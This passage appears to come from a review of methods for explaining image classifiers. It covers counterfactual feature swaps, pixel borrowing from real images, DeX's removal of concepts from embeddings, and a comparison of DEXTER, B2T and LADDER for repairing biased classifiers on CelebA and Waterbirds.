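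Two other methods, zero-shot textual explanations (ICLR 2025) and TEXTER (2026), also translate a classifier's own features into text. The text should therefore describe what the classifier has detected rather than everything in the photograph. But a map learned from images, like LADDER's, can add content when it translates the classifier's features into CLIP's. Suppose a classifier detects only snow, and 90% of the snowy pictures used to fit the map contain a sled. The map that best predicts CLIP's features will then translate snow into snow plus a strong sled component, and the explanation may include sleds even though the classifier doesn't recognise them. The map can also lose content, because CLIP may have no features that match a texture the classifier relies on.

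### Copying from another real image

Goyal and colleagues picked out the crested auklet's beak by swapping features inside the classifier. The network turns a photograph of a bird into a 7-by-7 grid of features. A program tries replacing each of the 49 cells with each of the 49 cells from a photograph of a second species, and keeps the swap that most raises the second species' probability. It repeats this until the prediction changes, which took an average of 5.3 swaps when the second species was similar to the first and 7.4 when it was one chosen at random.

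This method uses no generator, but people can't interpret a grid of features by looking at it. They are instead shown a composite of the two photographs, made afterwards, which isn't what the classifier scored. In one example, the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The choice of photograph also matters somewhat. Across different photographs of the second species, the best first swap was in the same place 78% of the time.

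Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that generative methods "explain one black-box model using another". They argue that a generated counterfactual may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's prior or a flaw in the search, and that it is hard to tell which. Their own method borrows pixel values from real images:

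1. For every training image that the classifier calls diseased, a tool named ReX covers parts of the image to find a small set of pixels that is enough for that answer.
2. Given an image classified as healthy, a program finds the most similar diseased image and looks up the values of those pixels.
3. It shifts the values inside a small rectangle on the healthy image towards the stored ones until the classifier's answer changes. If it doesn't change, the program tries a larger rectangle.

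The better of two variants changed the classifier's answer for 85% of brain scans and 67% of skin photographs while keeping the images close to the originals. A diffusion model had to alter the brain scans far more. A GAN turned the scans into nearly identical pictures, which suggests it had learned one easy way to change the answer. Kelly and colleagues add that shortcuts in the classifier may have made this worse.

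Testing for closeness to the original favours a method without an image prior. Unlike Bender and colleagues, who did so with their imitation classifier, Kelly and colleagues didn't check whether the changes also work on another network. Their method also discards the arrangement of the borrowed pixels. If a classifier recognises tumours by their shape, the edited rectangle will not show that shape, though it may still change the answer in some other way. This can be useful for an audit, because a patch with no medical meaning that turns "healthy" into "diseased" exposes a fault.

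### Removing concepts without redrawing the image

Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid changing pixels at all. Their system, DeX, explains why a classifier considers a photograph private. A vision-language model describes the photograph, and a language model condenses the description into tags, such as "woman" and "romantic moment". The program then subtracts up to three tags from the photograph's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it in a space shared by images and text:

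$$\hat{x} = x - \frac{e_c}{\lVert e_c \rVert}, \qquad e_c = E_T(\text{prompt with the concept}) - E_T(\text{neutral prompt})$$

Here $x$ is the embedding and $E_T$ is the text encoder. If the classifier now predicts "public", the removed tags are a candidate explanation. DeX found at least one such explanation for 99.4% of the correctly classified private photographs in one dataset and 92% in another.

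Baia and Cavallaro also added random noise to the embeddings, a control that most of the generator-based pipelines lack. With 200 random attempts per photograph, noise changed the classifier's prediction for 22% of the photographs in the first dataset and 46% in the second. When they counted only new predictions with at least 70% confidence, the shares fell to 3% and 26%, while DeX's success rate stayed high. A changed prediction is therefore weak evidence by itself, particularly since DeX can try 175 combinations on a photograph with ten tags.

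Nobody can look at an edited embedding to see what else has changed. Subtracting "baby" also reduced the similarity to "one year old", as it should, but subtracting "snow" might also reduce the similarity to "sled". DeX can therefore still make entangled edits, and they are harder to notice. It also needs correct tags, but for a photograph of six people around a table, the tags included only things such as chairs, cups and backpacks, even though the description mentioned the people. Baia and Cavallaro tested DeX only on simple classifiers that take such embeddings as input. Using it on an ordinary ImageNet classifier would first require a translation like LADDER's.

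### A direct comparison on CelebA and Waterbirds

Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER with B2T and LADDER by using each method's findings to repair a biased classifier. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst, such as blond men or waterbirds on land. The table also gives average accuracy in brackets.

| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
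| Ordinary training | 47.7% (94.9%) | 62.6% (97.3%) |
| Repaired with LADDER | 89.2% (89.8%) | 92.4% (93.1%) |
| Repaired with B2T | 90.4% (93.2%) | 90.7% (92.1%) |
| Repaired with DEXTER | 91.3% (91.7%) | 90.5% (92.0%) |
| Repaired with the true group labels | 90.0% (93.3%) | 89.9% (91.5%) |

DEXTER comes first on CelebA and LADDER on Waterbirds. The differences between DEXTER and B2T are no larger than the variation between B2T's runs, which had standard deviations of 0.9 points on CelebA and 0.3 on Waterbirds. DEXTER's words are therefore about as useful for this purpose as words taken from mistakes on real photographs, which is a good result because its search uses no photographs.

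However, only the search for words needs no data. To repair the classifier, Carnemolla and colleagues used CLIP to compare the words with the photographs in the dataset, and used the true class labels to sort the photographs into groups. They then retrained the classifier on the dataset with a method that focuses on the group where it performs worst. The DEXTER paper lists its method as the only one in the comparison that needs no data. This is true of the explanation, but the accuracy figures depended on the dataset.

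The figures for LADDER are harder to compare. Ghosh and colleagues report 88.9% for CelebA and 91.4% for Waterbirds in their main results, both lower than in the DEXTER paper. They also started with less biased classifiers, whose worst-group accuracy was 62.2% and 69.1%, and retrained only the final layer, with a separate version for each suspected attribute. Changing only the captioner moved their results by up to 2.9 points on CelebA and 1.7 on Waterbirds, which is about as much as the three methods differ.

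Worst-group accuracy is also a poor measure of which explanation is more faithful. All but one of the repaired classifiers did better than those trained with the true group labels, so a better explanation may have little room to raise the score. The words don't have to be precise either. DEXTER's list for blond hair was "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", which was good enough to sort the photographs even though two of the words don't indicate gender.

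### Combinations missing from the photographs

B2T and LADDER can find a spurious feature only if the dataset includes photographs that lack the feature and that the classifier gets wrong. Waterbirds has many of these because its makers pasted birds onto backgrounds from other photographs. Ordinary test sets may have none. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class. If 2% of all photographs of dog sleds had no snow, there would be a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) that all 50 showed snow. A classifier that relied entirely on snow could then get every photograph right, and B2T would have no mistakes to describe. Even one or two mistakes would be too few to yield a recurring keyword.

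A generator's main advantage over real images is that it can produce many examples of a rare combination, such as fifty images of sleds on grass. However, these images depend on the generator's own training data, and the generator is likely to be least reliable for such rare combinations.

Methods that don't use a generator can still depend on other trained models. B2T uses a captioner and CLIP, LADDER adds a language model, and DeX relies on a shared space for images and text. CLIP has spurious features of its own, as Augustin and colleagues showed with waffles that it labelled "waffle iron". The methods of Goyal and colleagues and of Kelly and colleagues use no other model to produce their explanations, but people have to work out what the change means.

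B2T or LADDER is the better starting point for a developer who has labelled photographs from the place where the classifier will be used. The mistakes they explain were made on real photographs, their frequency is known, and a keyword such as "cave" can be traced to the photographs behind it. The case for these methods is even stronger for medical images, where general-purpose generators are weakest and written reports may already exist. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, real radiology reports worked better than descriptions written by a vision-language model.

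A generator is the better choice when the photographs are unavailable, for instance because the classifier was released without its training data, or when two properties always appear together in them. It can also test a suspicion that came from real images. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on the chest tube to detect a collapsed lung could use an editor to remove the tube from X-rays it classifies correctly, and ask a radiologist to confirm that the lung still looks the same. For a simple object on a plain background, cutting and pasting real photographs may be enough, as it was for Waterbirds.
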